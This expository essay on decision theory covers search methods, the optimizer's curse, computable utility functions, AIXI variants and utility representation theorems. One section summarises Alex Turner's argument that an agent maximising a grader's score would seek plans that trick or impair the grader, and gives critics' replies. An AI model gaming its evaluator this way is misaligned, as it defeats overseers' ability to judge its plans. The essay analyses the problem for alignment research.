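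The stones puzzle allows a similar shortcut. Nesterov mentions a method whose number of steps depends mainly on the total weight of the stones. In a simple version, we go through the stones one by one and keep a list of all the weights that a pile made from them could have. If none of the 50 stones weighs more than 100 grams, the list never has more than 5,001 entries, so 50 rounds take about 250,000 steps instead of 560 trillion checks. This works only because we know that the score comes from adding up weights. Someone who could only submit divisions and learn whether they balanced would have to try them one by one.

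### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, qualifies the claim that one search procedure serves any goal. They showed that any two search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well after the same number of tests, when averaged over every function that assigns scores from a finite set to a finite set of options.

With three options that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Any two options a searcher tests will both score 0 under two of these functions, so the searcher finds a 1 under the other six. This holds even if it uses the first score to choose the second option, because each untested option scores 1 under exactly half of the functions consistent with that score. On average over all functions, then, the scores a searcher has seen don't help it predict the rest, and hill climbing does no better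 than random search or a method that always moves away from its best results.

The theorem depends on giving every function equal weight. Most of these functions are noise and can't be described more briefly than by listing all their scores. The scores from the baker's customers do have a pattern, because loaves that differ by one degree taste almost the same. When similar options tend to have similar scores, hill climbing has an advantage, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also covers only the number of tests, not the computing time between them, and it doesn't apply to someone who can read the formula for U.

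A general-purpose searcher can be applied to any goal, but it beats blind guessing only on goals with the kind of regularity it exploits. A designer who picks a method that works well has already used some knowledge of U, or of the sort of function U is likely to be. So the successful uses of black-box search don't quite support the idea of an agent that knows nothing about its utility function except the values the function returns.

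### How search finds an evaluator's errors

The agent usually queries an evaluator that differs from U, and searching for the highest score then introduces a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this bias in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended project will tend to be worth less than its estimate, because consultants are more likely to recommend a project if they have overestimated it.

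Suppose every option has a true value of 0, and each score contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Smith and Winkler report that the highest of three scores averages 0.85 and the highest of ten averages 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the distribution behind these figures. The highest of n scores is below a value v only if all n scores are, so the probability of this is the probability for a single score raised to the power n. The highest score averages about 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.2 with 1,000, although the true value of the winning option is still 0.

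The bias doesn't require the options to be equally good. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the option with the highest true value, and on average that option's score equals its true value. The winner's true value can't be higher than that, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true value.

The winner's score is less inflated when the options' true values are further apart. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With −3, 0 and 3, the excess is only 0.07 and the agent picks correctly 98% of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives these figures. It replaced an excess of 0.22 in the first case, which came from an error in their simulation, so the curse is more persistent than the original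 paper suggested. The curse also weakens if the errors are positively correlated. An analyst who overestimates the amount of oil in a field will overrate every plan for drilling there, which does little to change how the plans rank.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule. If true values average 0 and vary as much as the errors do, a score of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5. When all the scores are equally reliable and every option has the same prior, this lowers the estimates without changing their order, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it.

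When some estimates are more reliable than others, correcting for their errors can change which option an agent chooses. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box says 50 and is exact. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them says 60. Someone who knows this should suspect that the 60 is high mainly because of error, not because the box holds more coins. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes, so anyone who chose the box labelled 60 would have got five fewer coins than the exact box held.

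Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires probabilities, and one needs a source for them. If the prior or the assumed size of the errors is wrong for some unusual kind of option, a wide search is likely to find options of that kind.

The number of options an agent tests matters most when large errors are rare. Suppose an evaluator scores nearly every option exactly, and the true values follow the same normal distribution as the errors above. For one option in a million, regardless of its true value, the evaluator returns a score of 10. An agent that tests ten options will almost certainly meet none of these, and its choice will be worth 1.54 on average. An agent that tests ten million will meet about ten. The best of the correctly scored options will score only a little over 5, so the agent will choose one of the wrongly scored ones, which are worth 0 on average, less than the choice of the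 agent that tested ten.

### Agents that aim at the score

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, built on the optimizer's curse to argue against designs in which one component proposes plans, another, the grader, scores them, and the agent aims only to find the plan with the highest grade. The grader may be a panel of people, a network that has learned to predict human ratings, or a formula for expected utility. Turner objects that such an agent doesn't want what the grader is meant to measure. If the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent has no reason to prefer a plan that produces diamonds over one that tricks the grader into predicting them, and it will choose the trick if that earns a higher grade.

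He compares two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. While they are young, they behave alike. As the second child grows cleverer, he notices what sways her judgement, such as her liking for one of the teachers, and spends his time on that. With enough intelligence, he might find some argument or strange display that makes her rate a day without any work absurdly highly. The first child has no reason to look for such things, since they wouldn't help him work hard.

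Turner thinks the problem arises for every goal, however simple. An agent that could search all possible plans for the one graded best at planting flowers would also end up exploiting the grader. A more capable grader wouldn't solve the problem, in his view, because a more capable agent would be looking for the grader's mistakes. Even if a group of wise people had 5,000 years to assess each plan, some plan would probably contain a sequence of events that impaired their judgement. He accepts some comparisons of options. A person who picks one of three research projects while in a bad mood may choose badly, but a disastrous error is unlikely with only three options.

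Critics replied that the first child's design has a similar difficulty at an earlier stage, because somebody had to give him his values and could have got them slightly wrong. He might have come to value difficult work for its own sake, and so enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. An agent that skilfully pursues a mistaken value may do as much damage as one that exploits a mistaken grader. The choice between the designs would then depend on which mistakes are smaller in practice, which Turner's argument doesn't establish. The critics added that a grader needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't find its errors by searching. They also said that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safe, since its safety also depends on how it came up with those plans.

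Turner answered that the two kinds of mistake differ. A person can love a friend without having an exactly correct definition of friendship, and an imperfect value needn't lead to disaster. An agent that acts on its values tries to avoid plans that would deceive it about them, whereas an agent that maximises a grade looks for such plans. This is persuasive where the agent can recognise an error, but less so in borderline cases. An agent that makes diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves a few impurities, and have to decide whether the result still counts as diamond. Its interest in efficiency then favours stretching its concept of diamond, much as a search for high grades favours plans that exploit the grader's errors.

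Another reply is that an agent can keep its evaluator but give up unlimited search. Before searching every possible plan for the highest score, the agent could use its evaluator to score the search itself. If it understands the optimizer's curse, it will predict that the search would end in a plan that only looks good, so it will give the search a low score and not carry it out. To predict this, the agent has to know where its evaluator is likely to go wrong, which it can't learn from the scores alone.

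## What the computability requirement rules out

When a utility function takes infinite worlds as inputs, requiring it to be computable limits what the agent can want. It excludes any preference for which a finite history, however long, can fail to determine the utility even approximately.

### Why computable utility functions are continuous

Suppose a program F computes U. Given a world ω and an error margin ε, F reads finitely many bits of ω, say the first n, then halts and prints a number q within ε of U(ω). Given any other world with the same first n bits, F goes through the same steps and prints the same q, which must also be within ε of that world's utility. So the bits after the nth can change the utility by at most 2ε. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives this bound as ε, but either bound shows that U is continuous, because the argument works for every ε above zero.

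For infinite bit-strings, we can show further that for each ε, some fixed number of bits is enough for every world. Suppose no number were enough. Then for every length there would be worlds on which F reads further than that. There are only two possible first bits, so at least one of them begins worlds on which F reads arbitrarily far. We write that bit down, then choose each later bit in the same way. F must halt on the resulting infinite world after reading some number of bits, so it halts at the same point on every world that begins with those bits. This contradicts our choice of those bits, which begin worlds on which F reads arbitrarily far.

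A computable utility function on infinite bit-strings is therefore bounded. If F can approximate U to within 1 by reading at most N bits, it can print at most 2^N different numbers at that margin, and U is always within 1 of one of them.

Demski notes that the requirement therefore also rules out the St. Petersburg paradox. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^t units of utility if the first heads comes on toss t. Each t has probability 2^(−t), so it contributes 2^(−t) × 2^t = 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount for one game. No computable function on infinite bit-strings can assign these prizes, because they have no upper limit.

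### The button and the all-zero world

Demski's main example is the procrastination utility, which is 10 if the agent ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We write the world as a string with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. Suppose F is meant to compute this utility to within 1.

1. In the all-zero world, U is −10, so F must halt and print a number between −11 and −9.
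2. When it halts, it has read only some finite number of bits, n, all of them 0.
3. In the world where the push comes on day n + 1, F reads the same n zeros, so it prints the same number.
4. But U is 10 in that world, so F should have printed a number between 9 and 11.

Every program therefore fails in at least one world. A program that waits for a 1 before printing 10 is right whenever there is a push, but it runs forever in the all-zero world. A program that prints −10 after a million days without a 1 always halts, but it is wrong if the push comes later. A wider margin of error helps only when it reaches 10, and then a program can print 0 for every world without reading any input.

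Only the all-zero world causes this trouble, but the agent can't ignore it. On any given day the agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, and if it always waits, it gets the all-zero world. Including the agent's source code in the description doesn't help in general, because predicting whether the agent will ever push can be as hard as the halting problem. The original procrastination paradox was about this difficulty, where each agent in an endless series trusts the next to push the button, so none does.

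### Machines that may never halt

Readers of the post suggested examples with computers in place of buttons. In one, a computer simulates some machine, and the agent gains one unit of utility if the machine ever halts. The reader who proposed this thought one could build it today with a cryptocurrency payment. Another reader objected that such a device can only put money into a wallet, which is of little use to an owner who dies before the machine halts. That is a fair point about money, but people also care about things that happen after they die.

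Suppose each world's description begins with the text of a machine and continues with an accurate record of its run, with a 1 at the step where it halts. This resembles the button example, except that the agent may push the button on any day, whereas the machine's text already determines whether it halts. Nothing after the text can change the utility, so U is continuous on these worlds. But U is still uncomputable. If a program could compute it, we could take any machine, write out its text, generate the record by running it, and use the program to find out whether the machine halts.

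Continuity is therefore necessary for computability but not sufficient. *Does the Utility Function Halt?* gives a shorter example, similar to the earlier one of an agent that values programs by whether they halt. We number the possible universes and assign $1 to each universe whose number describes a halting machine and $0 to the others.

Another reader imagined a set of utopias, one for each Turing machine, identical except that each lasts only until its machine halts. A computable utility function can rank every everlasting utopia above all the others, although the reader claimed that none could. Suppose a utopia that lasts t years has utility 1 − 2^(−t), and an everlasting one has utility 1. Every everlasting utopia then scores higher than every temporary one. If the machines take one step per year, a program can compute a utopia's utility to within 1/128 by simulating seven steps of its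 machine.

A computable utility function can't keep a fixed gap between everlasting and temporary utopias. Suppose everlasting utopias had utility 1, temporary ones had at most 0.9, and each utopia lasted exactly as long as some machine ran. A program that computed these utilities to within 0.04 could then tell which machines never halt, which no program can do.

The gap matters when the agent gambles. With utilities of 1 − 2^(−t), the agent prefers a guaranteed ten years, worth 0.99902, to a gamble with a 99.9% chance of an everlasting utopia and a 0.1% chance of nothing, worth 0.999. If the utility rose more slowly, the agent might need ten billion years to turn down the gamble, but with any continuous function it prefers some finite duration. Whether the requirement excludes something people want may therefore depend on whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out can ever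 be almost as good as one that never ends. Someone who thinks it can't, however long the civilisation lasts, has a discontinuous preference.

### Whether there is a best choice

An advocate of computable utility can welcome these exclusions, because an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which pushing a button for the first time on day t has utility 1 − 1/t and never pushing it has utility 0. Pushing on day 10 gives the agent 0.9, and pushing on day 100 gives it 0.99. Whichever day the agent picks, the next day would have been better, but if it waits forever it gets 0.

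If the options are infinite bit-strings and utility is continuous, some option has maximum utility, and we can find it one bit at a time. Let s be the smallest number that no option's utility exceeds. Some options have utilities arbitrarily close to s, so there must be such options among those starting with 0 or among those starting with 1. We choose a first bit that keeps them available, then choose each later bit the same way. Every finite prefix of the resulting string is shared by options with utilities arbitrarily close to s. By continuity, the string's own utility is s, so no option is better.

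If we try this with Wyeth and Hutter's button, we choose to wait every day, because payments close to 1 are still available after each wait. The result is the all-zero string, which pays 0. If never pushing paid 1 instead, U would be continuous and computable, and the best policy would be never to push. To compute U to within 0.01, a program could read the first 100 days and print 1 − 1/t if it found a push on day t, or 1 if it didn't.

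Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, calls discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated", partly because they may have no optimal policy. She also thinks that researchers should thoroughly understand the simplest interesting case before generalising, and that they don't yet have that understanding of agents with computable utility functions.

The argument from best policies supports continuity but not computability, since the utility function for worlds that begin with a machine's text is continuous but not computable. Some discontinuous functions also have a maximum. Under the procrastination utility, pushing the button on any day achieves the highest possible value, 10. An agent that prefers that nobody ever push the button also has a best policy, which is to leave it alone.

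An agent without a best option can also settle for one that brings its utility close to the upper limit. With Wyeth and Hutter's button, the agent can push on day 100 and be within 0.01 of that limit. Demski similarly suggests trying to limit how much an agent loses instead of requiring it to be optimal, though he expects this to be harder for utilities than for beliefs.

Another objection, raised earlier, is that the convenience of computable goals is no evidence that anyone's actual goals are computable. Demski similarly wants a theory that covers every coherent preference, so that it doesn't accidentally exclude some that people have. He concedes he hasn't shown that this generality leads to better results.

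This is a strong objection to using the requirement to describe people. The lack of a best policy is a good reason for a designer to give a machine a continuous goal, but it doesn't show that a person who wants the button pushed is making a mistake. The objection is much weaker as a guide to how an agent with such a preference should act. Demski accepts that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so he thinks people would have to judge for themselves when it has waited too long.

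### Changing the description of the worlds

Whether the procrastination utility is computable may depend on how we describe worlds. If we began each description with an extra bit, 1 if anyone ever pushes the button and 0 if nobody does, a program could compute the utility by reading that bit. Demski pointed out that the string 1000... would then describe no world, because its first bit indicates a push but the rest of the string records none. He challenged his readers to find a way of describing worlds that makes this utility computable, covers every world and leaves no meaningless strings.

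One can meet these terms by letting 1000... be a second name for the world in which the push comes on day 1. Every string then describes a world, but a program can't always work out whether there was a push on day 1, because after it reads a 1 and any number of zeros, a later 1 may still show that the push came on another day.

Any description that meets Demski's terms has a defect of this kind. Suppose every string describes a world, and programs can compute both U and whether a push occurred on any given day. We list a string for a world whose first push is on day 1, another for day 2, and so on. As before, we can build a string s one bit at a time so that infinitely many strings on the list share each finite beginning of s. All the listed strings have utility 10, so by continuity s does too, and it describes a push on some day k. A program can establish that this push occurred from a finite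 beginning of s. But some listed strings with the same beginning have their first push after day k, so the program gets those wrong.

Allowing meaningless strings can make U computable, but it loses the guarantee of a best policy, which was the main reason for wanting U to be computable. Suppose we add the extra bit to the descriptions for Wyeth and Hutter's button. If the bit is 0, a program prints 0. If it is 1, the program reads on until it finds the push, which must come eventually, and prints 1 − 1/t. U is now computable on every string that describes a world, but there is still no best day to push. Choosing one bit at a time leads to 1000..., which describes no world.

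Another critic of Demski proposed having only two outcomes, "pushed" and "never pushed", so that a table with two entries computes U. Demski objected that an agent observes only whether a push happens on a particular day, which two outcomes can't represent. The critic replied that the outcomes the agent values don't have to include everything it has beliefs about. That is true, but the agent still has to work out how likely each policy is to lead to a push. The critic accepted that the proposal moves all the difficulty into the probabilities, and assumed that some other method would supply them.

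*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that, even in a trivial environment, no program can approximate the value of certain objectives for every computable policy. The environment has two possible worlds, which differ only in one hidden bit, and at each step the agent can wait or reveal the bit. The result covers any objective that ranks revealing the bit at the start above always waiting and that meets a monotonicity condition. For any Turing machine, we can write a policy that simulates it step by step, waits while it is running, and reveals the bit if it halts. A program that could approximate the objective's value for every computable policy could therefore solve the halting problem.

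An agent in this environment can still choose well by revealing the bit immediately. The theorem rules out an algorithm that evaluates every policy, but not necessarily one that selects a good policy from a more limited set.

### Utilities a program can only approach

Some uncomputable utility functions are much less troublesome than others. A function U is *lower semicomputable* if a program, given a world, can print an endless sequence of numbers that never decreases and converges to U from below. There may be no way to tell how close the numbers are to the right value at any point. If the sequence instead never increases and converges to U from above, the function is *upper semicomputable*. Wyeth and Hutter call a function estimable if it is both. Such a function is also computable, because a program can compute U to within ε by extending both sequences until they are less than ε apart.

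The procrastination utility is lower semicomputable, because a program can print −10 until it finds a push and 10 from then on, like the person who judged her world every evening. It isn't upper semicomputable, because any function that is both is computable and this utility is not. If an agent instead wants nobody ever to push the button, the program's guess starts high and may fall, so the agent's utility function is upper semicomputable. The same is true if the agent wants nothing ever to destroy all life in the universe.

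A function is *limit-computable* if a program can print guesses that converge to it, even if the guesses go up and down. Suppose an agent gains 1 if anyone ever pushes a red button and loses 1 if anyone ever pushes a blue one. This utility is limit-computable, because a program can start at 0 and change its guess at most twice. But the program can't approach the utility only from below. In a world without any pushes, its guess would eventually have to rise above −0.5. If someone then pushed the blue button, the true value would be −1 and the guess would already be too high. For the same reason, the red button prevents the program from approaching the utility only from above.

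Some preferences can't be computed even by a program that may keep revising its guesses forever, as long as they converge to the correct utility. Suppose U is 1 if people push a button on infinitely many days and 0 otherwise. For any such program, we can construct a world where it fails. We supply days without a push until the guess falls below 0.5, which it must do because the correct value would be 0 if no more pushes came. Then we supply days with a push until the guess rises above 0.5, and keep alternating. The resulting world has infinitely many pushes, so its utility is 1, but the guesses keep falling below 0.5 and never converge to 1.

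| What the agent wants | How a program's guess behaves | Type of function |
|---|---|---|
| Good days, each worth half as much as the day before | Approaches the value with a known error | Computable |
| A push on some day | Starts low and may rise once | Lower semicomputable |
| No push on any day | Starts high and may fall once | Upper semicomputable |
| A red push at some time and no blue push | May rise once and fall once | Limit-computable |
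| Pushes on infinitely many days | May never settle | Not limit-computable |

One reader thought computability was obviously too strong a requirement and preferred something like lower semicomputability. Another replied that a machine's halting could just as well be bad as good, so this reasoning leads to accepting all limit-computable functions. The second reader doubted that all of these were legitimate utility functions.

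These weaker types of computability are of limited use to an agent that has to act. An agent with a lower semicomputable utility function can eventually confirm that a world is good enough, but it may never be able to confirm that a world is bad. If it has examined two plans as far as Tuesday and found no push in either, it guesses −10 for both, even if one of them includes a push on Wednesday.

### Unbounded utilities

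Computable utility functions are bounded when the inputs are infinite strings of bits, but they can be unbounded if a single observation can be any natural number. For example, U could equal the first number the agent observes. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that expected utility is undefined for such functions if the agent assigns positive probability to every computable environment.

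In de Blanc's model, the agent submits a number to an unknown environment and receives a number in return. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far. Each has a positive probability, which may shrink further down a numbered list of programs, but no faster than some computable function does. De Blanc proves that if the utility function U is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of submitting any untested number is undefined, because the sum that defines it doesn't converge.

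The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Informally, a few extra symbols make a program only slightly less probable, but they can raise its output from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on a fixed untested input. B is related to the busy beaver numbers, and no computable function can stay above it forever. De Blanc converts the programs that produce these record outputs into hypotheses that fit the agent's data and give utilities of at least B(x) in absolute value. The probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink only at a computable rate, so B outpaces them infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 or at most −1 to the expected utility sum, so it can't converge.

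Expected utilities always converge for bounded functions, so under these assumptions they converge for a computable utility function if and only if it is bounded. *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* challenges this result by choosing a particular set of hypotheses, but de Blanc's theorem requires the set to contain every computable function that fits the data. A chosen set can give a finite expected utility. For example, if hypothesis n has probability 2^(−n) and gives utility n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, the expected utility is 2.

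de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. It also covers some uncomputable functions. U need not be computable as long as a program can find finite beginnings that guarantee as much utility as we like. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. The St. Petersburg utility meets this condition even when observations are single bits, because a run of tails followed by heads guarantees a known prize, and the prizes have no limit. Further observations don't solve the problem, as Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted them with certainty.

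De Blanc considers several ways to avoid the problem, the simplest of which is to use a bounded utility function. Another is to consider fewer environments. The utility function could also depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. De Blanc assumes that it depends only on perceptions, but he calls this assumption philosophically questionable because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

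He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives (the length of the shortest program that generates it). This function is unbounded, but its expected value is finite for every policy, which is not true of any unbounded computable utility function in this setting. A simple environment and a simple policy can produce only simple sequences, so high utilities have low probabilities.

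### AIXI with other utility functions

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter replace its total reward with a general utility function over histories of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous. There are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so a continuous utility function is also bounded, and de Blanc's problem doesn't arise. The proof doesn't require the utility function to be computable.

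Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it can equally well represent ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which assumes the worst possible continuation wherever a prediction is missing.

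The two interpretations can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a missing prediction means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will continue to receive at least the smallest possible reward, 1. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

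Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a non-negative U is continuous and lower semicomputable, and the agent's probabilities are lower semicomputable, then the Choquet expected utility of each policy is lower semicomputable, as is that of the best policy. A program that estimates this utility treats missing predictions as the worst case, so its estimate can only rise as it runs longer and finds more of them. If missing predictions instead mean death, a new prediction can also lower the estimate when some rewards are negative, because death may be better than what would otherwise follow. The expected utility is then not lower semicomputable in general.

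The theorem doesn't make AIXI computable. It doesn't directly improve on earlier methods of approximating AIXI either, because those need only limit-computable expected utilities. It doesn't cover the procrastination utility, which is lower semicomputable but not continuous. Wyeth and Hutter intend to study a larger class of utility functions, including some that are further from being computable.

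## Choosing by comparison without evaluating

The argument from use assumes that an agent can use U only by obtaining its values. One reader of Demski's post replied that people constantly optimise for things they can't evaluate. They need only judge which of two options is better, and they usually judge by the immediate effects, without working out where either option finally leads.

The reader gave three examples. A general wants to maximise his side's chance of winning a war. He can't calculate that chance from everything he knows, and he makes most daily decisions without thinking through a complete plan for victory. But he can tell that some actions make victory more likely, and he can prioritise those that help most. A company owner wants to maximise profit, but she doesn't forecast profit under every option. She sees that she can gain one thing by giving up another, and compares rough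 values she already has in mind for the two. Someone who finds a $100 bill on the ground picks it up without first deciding what to spend it on.

### Why comparing can be easier

Two options usually share most of their consequences, and the shared ones don't affect which option is better. Suppose a company's owner can pay $400 for a repair that will prevent the loss of two hours of production, and she values an hour of production at $300. The repair leaves her $200 better off whether the company makes or loses a million dollars this year, so she can estimate how much it changes the year's profit without estimating the profit itself.

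An agent can compare options even when no program can evaluate U. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from an extra $100 and 5 units if anyone ever pushes a certain button. The agent finds a $100 bill and knows that taking it won't affect whether anyone pushes the button. Taking the bill is then better by exactly 1 unit, although the agent may never learn the utility of the world it lives in. So the premise that an agent has to obtain the values of U to use it is false. The weaker premise that the agent has to obtain differences in utility doesn't imply that U is computable, because the differences can be computable for every pair of options the agent meets even when the values are not.

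The shortcut works only if everything else really is equal. If the repair crew would otherwise have fixed a more important machine, the owner has compared the wrong things. In the reader's examples, experience suggests that indirect effects are small or could go either way. That may not be true for a general who has just been offered a surprisingly easy victory.

The reader suggested that when the options differ in the uncomputable part, the agent could look for a proof that one is better, or guess, perhaps with the help of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. For example, suppose one bet yields 1 unit of utility if program M ever halts, and another yields the same if program N ever halts. M searches for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and halts if it finds one. N does the same for an odd perfect number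 that is also a multiple of 5. If N halts, M must halt too, so the bet on M is at least as good. The agent can prove this in one line without finding out whether either program halts.

No program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether a bet that the first halts is strictly better than a bet that the second halts. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by comparing each program with one that obviously runs forever, because the first bet is then strictly better exactly when the first program halts. An agent that looks for proofs therefore needs a deadline, after which it guesses or leaves the two bets unranked.

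### Where the rough values come from

Demski was attacking reductive utility and agreed that it doesn't sound very tempting once written out, but he thought its advocate could answer the owner's example. He compared her rough values to those in AlphaGo, a program that learns to estimate how good a Go position is. An agent learns such estimates from feedback, and feedback requires something to compute U at some point. On this view, the agent can score a completely described world from the start but has to learn to judge uncertain situations. So one might still reasonably think that U has to be computable.

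The general could get his rough values from war games. Suppose he holds a certain bridge in 100 games and wins 70 of them, then gives it up in 100 similar games and wins 55. He now knows that holding such a bridge adds about 15 percentage points to his chance of victory, and he can use this in the field without calculating that chance. But to get this estimate, he needed an umpire to name the winner of each of the 200 games.

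Designers of artificial agents face the same need. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that nobody can build agents that optimise for arbitrary goals in the real world as AIXI would, so any agent built for a complex goal must use a learned model of utility. The model usually learns from examples of states paired with their utilities, which the environment or the designers have to supply. This supports both the reader's claim that agents in practice don't consult the true U when they act and Demski's point that somebody has to supply examples of it.

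However, the umpire has to score only 200 games, not every possible war, and a program can always reproduce a finite list of scores from a table. Feedback therefore requires U to be available for the cases in the training set, which doesn't make it computable everywhere. The advocate still needs some reason to think that whoever scored those cases could have scored any others.

Another reader replied that a goal need only be decidable in the cases that usually arise. Perhaps no program can determine who won the war in every possible state of the world, because some states are too strange for the question to have a clear answer. If such states are very unlikely, the general can ignore them. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the umpire can't name a winner in one game out of a thousand. Scoring those games as defeats changes the general's expected utility by at most 0.001.

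This works well for wars, where the undecided cases are rare and have little to do with the general's choices. It works less well if the agent searches hard for high scores, because it may then find unusual plans that lead to states the umpire can't judge properly. For some goals, the undecided cases are common and all of one kind. Suppose an agent wants to learn which programs halt, and its designers run 1,000 programs for an hour each. If 600 halt, the designers don't know the correct label for most of the other 400. If they leave out all 400, every example in the training set is a program that halts. If they label all 400 "never halts", the agent learns to predict which programs halt within an hour, which is a different, computable goal.

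The umpire might instead say only which of two battles went better, and the general might learn from these comparisons. Demski's objection would then apply to the umpire's ability to compare, so it matters whether someone who can compare reliably can already evaluate.

### Getting values back from comparisons

Some economists have treated comparison as more basic than evaluation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto, in the early 20th century, doubted that numerical utilities made sense and held that people's choices were the only secure basis for judgements about utility. But little is needed to derive numerical utilities from choices.

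Suppose a traveller can say which of any two holidays she prefers, or that she likes them equally. We give the first holiday she mentions, Amsterdam, the number 0. She prefers Cardiff, so it gets 1. Bangkok falls between the two and gets 1/2. Dublin is worse than Amsterdam, so it gets −1. If she likes a later holiday exactly as much as an earlier one, it gets the same number. Otherwise it gets the number halfway between those of the holidays ranked just above and below it, or 1 more than the highest number if it is the new best, or 1 less than the lowest if it is the new worst. A program that can put questions to the traveller can compute these numbers for as many holidays as we like. The numbers reproduce her ranking, but the gaps between them reflect only the order in which she mentioned the holidays.

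To get meaningful gaps between utilities, we have to ask about lotteries. Let the worst outcome have utility 0 and the best 1, and let x be an outcome in between. If the agent prefers x to a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the best outcome and a 2/3 chance of the worst, then x has a utility above 1/3. Searching for x's utility by starting with a 1/2 chance and repeatedly halving the interval can fail. For the traveller, Bangkok had a utility of exactly 3/4. The first comparison would show that she prefers Bangkok to a 1/2 chance of Cardiff, and the second would be with a 3/4 chance. She is indifferent between these, so a procedure that halts only when it finds a strict preference would run forever.

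We can avoid this by asking two questions in parallel, running a few steps of each in turn:

1. Is x better than a 1/3 chance of the best outcome?
2. Is a 2/3 chance of the best outcome better than x?

Every number is above 1/3 or below 2/3, so at least one question has the answer yes and eventually halts. If the first halts, the utility of x lies between 1/3 and 1. If the second halts, it lies between 0 and 2/3. Either result cuts the interval by a third, and we can then ask two new questions at points one third and two thirds of the way along what remains. For Bangkok, only the first question halts in round one, which leaves the interval from 1/3 to 1. The next two questions use chances of 5/9 and 7/9. Bangkok is better than the first lottery and worse than the second, so both questions would halt, and we can use whichever halts first.

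After n rounds the interval has length (2/3)^n. This is about 0.0116 after eleven rounds and about 0.0077 after twelve, so twelve rounds are enough to determine the utility to within 0.01. Ties never block the procedure, because a utility can't equal both of the chances in a round.

Comparisons also work for outcomes better than our chosen "best" one. If a 1/2 chance of a new outcome, and otherwise the worst outcome, is better than getting the old best outcome for certain, the new outcome has a utility above 2. Lopez-Wild uses comparisons like these in his proof to find which simple lotteries have utilities above or below any given fraction.

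### The computable representation theorem

Lopez-Wild published the general result in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025. The theorem keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and adds a two-part requirement that the ranking of lotteries be what he calls "computable continuous".

The ranking must be continuous, meaning that if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, a small enough change in either doesn't undo the preference. For every simple lottery, a program must also be able to list descriptions that together cover every lottery strictly better than it, and do the same for every lottery strictly worse. A simple lottery has finitely many outcomes, all from a fixed list, and its probabilities are fractions. The full set of outcomes can be much larger, such as all real numbers or all infinite strings of bits, as long as the listed outcomes come arbitrarily close to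 every other outcome and a program can compute the distances between them.

If a ranking meets these conditions, a program can compute a utility function whose expected values give the same ranking. As before, the function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, but the new zero and unit must also be computable. The proof treats the agent's preferences as something a program can query, so an observer, such as an economist, who could get answers about an agent's preferences between lotteries could also calculate that agent's utilities.

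The original proof shows that for each lottery in the middle, exactly one chance of the best outcome makes the agent indifferent. It doesn't give this result, because it gives no way to calculate that chance. Halving the interval failed because it meant waiting for exact indifference.

Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a program can compute a utility function on a computably compact set of outcomes, then ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies all the conditions above. A set is computably compact if a program, given an endless list of regions that together cover the set, can find a point in the list where the regions so far already cover the set. The set of infinite bit-strings is computably compact. If each region consists of all the strings with a certain beginning, the program can read down the list until, for some length, every finite string of that length starts with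 one of the beginnings read so far. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds for sets that aren't computably compact.

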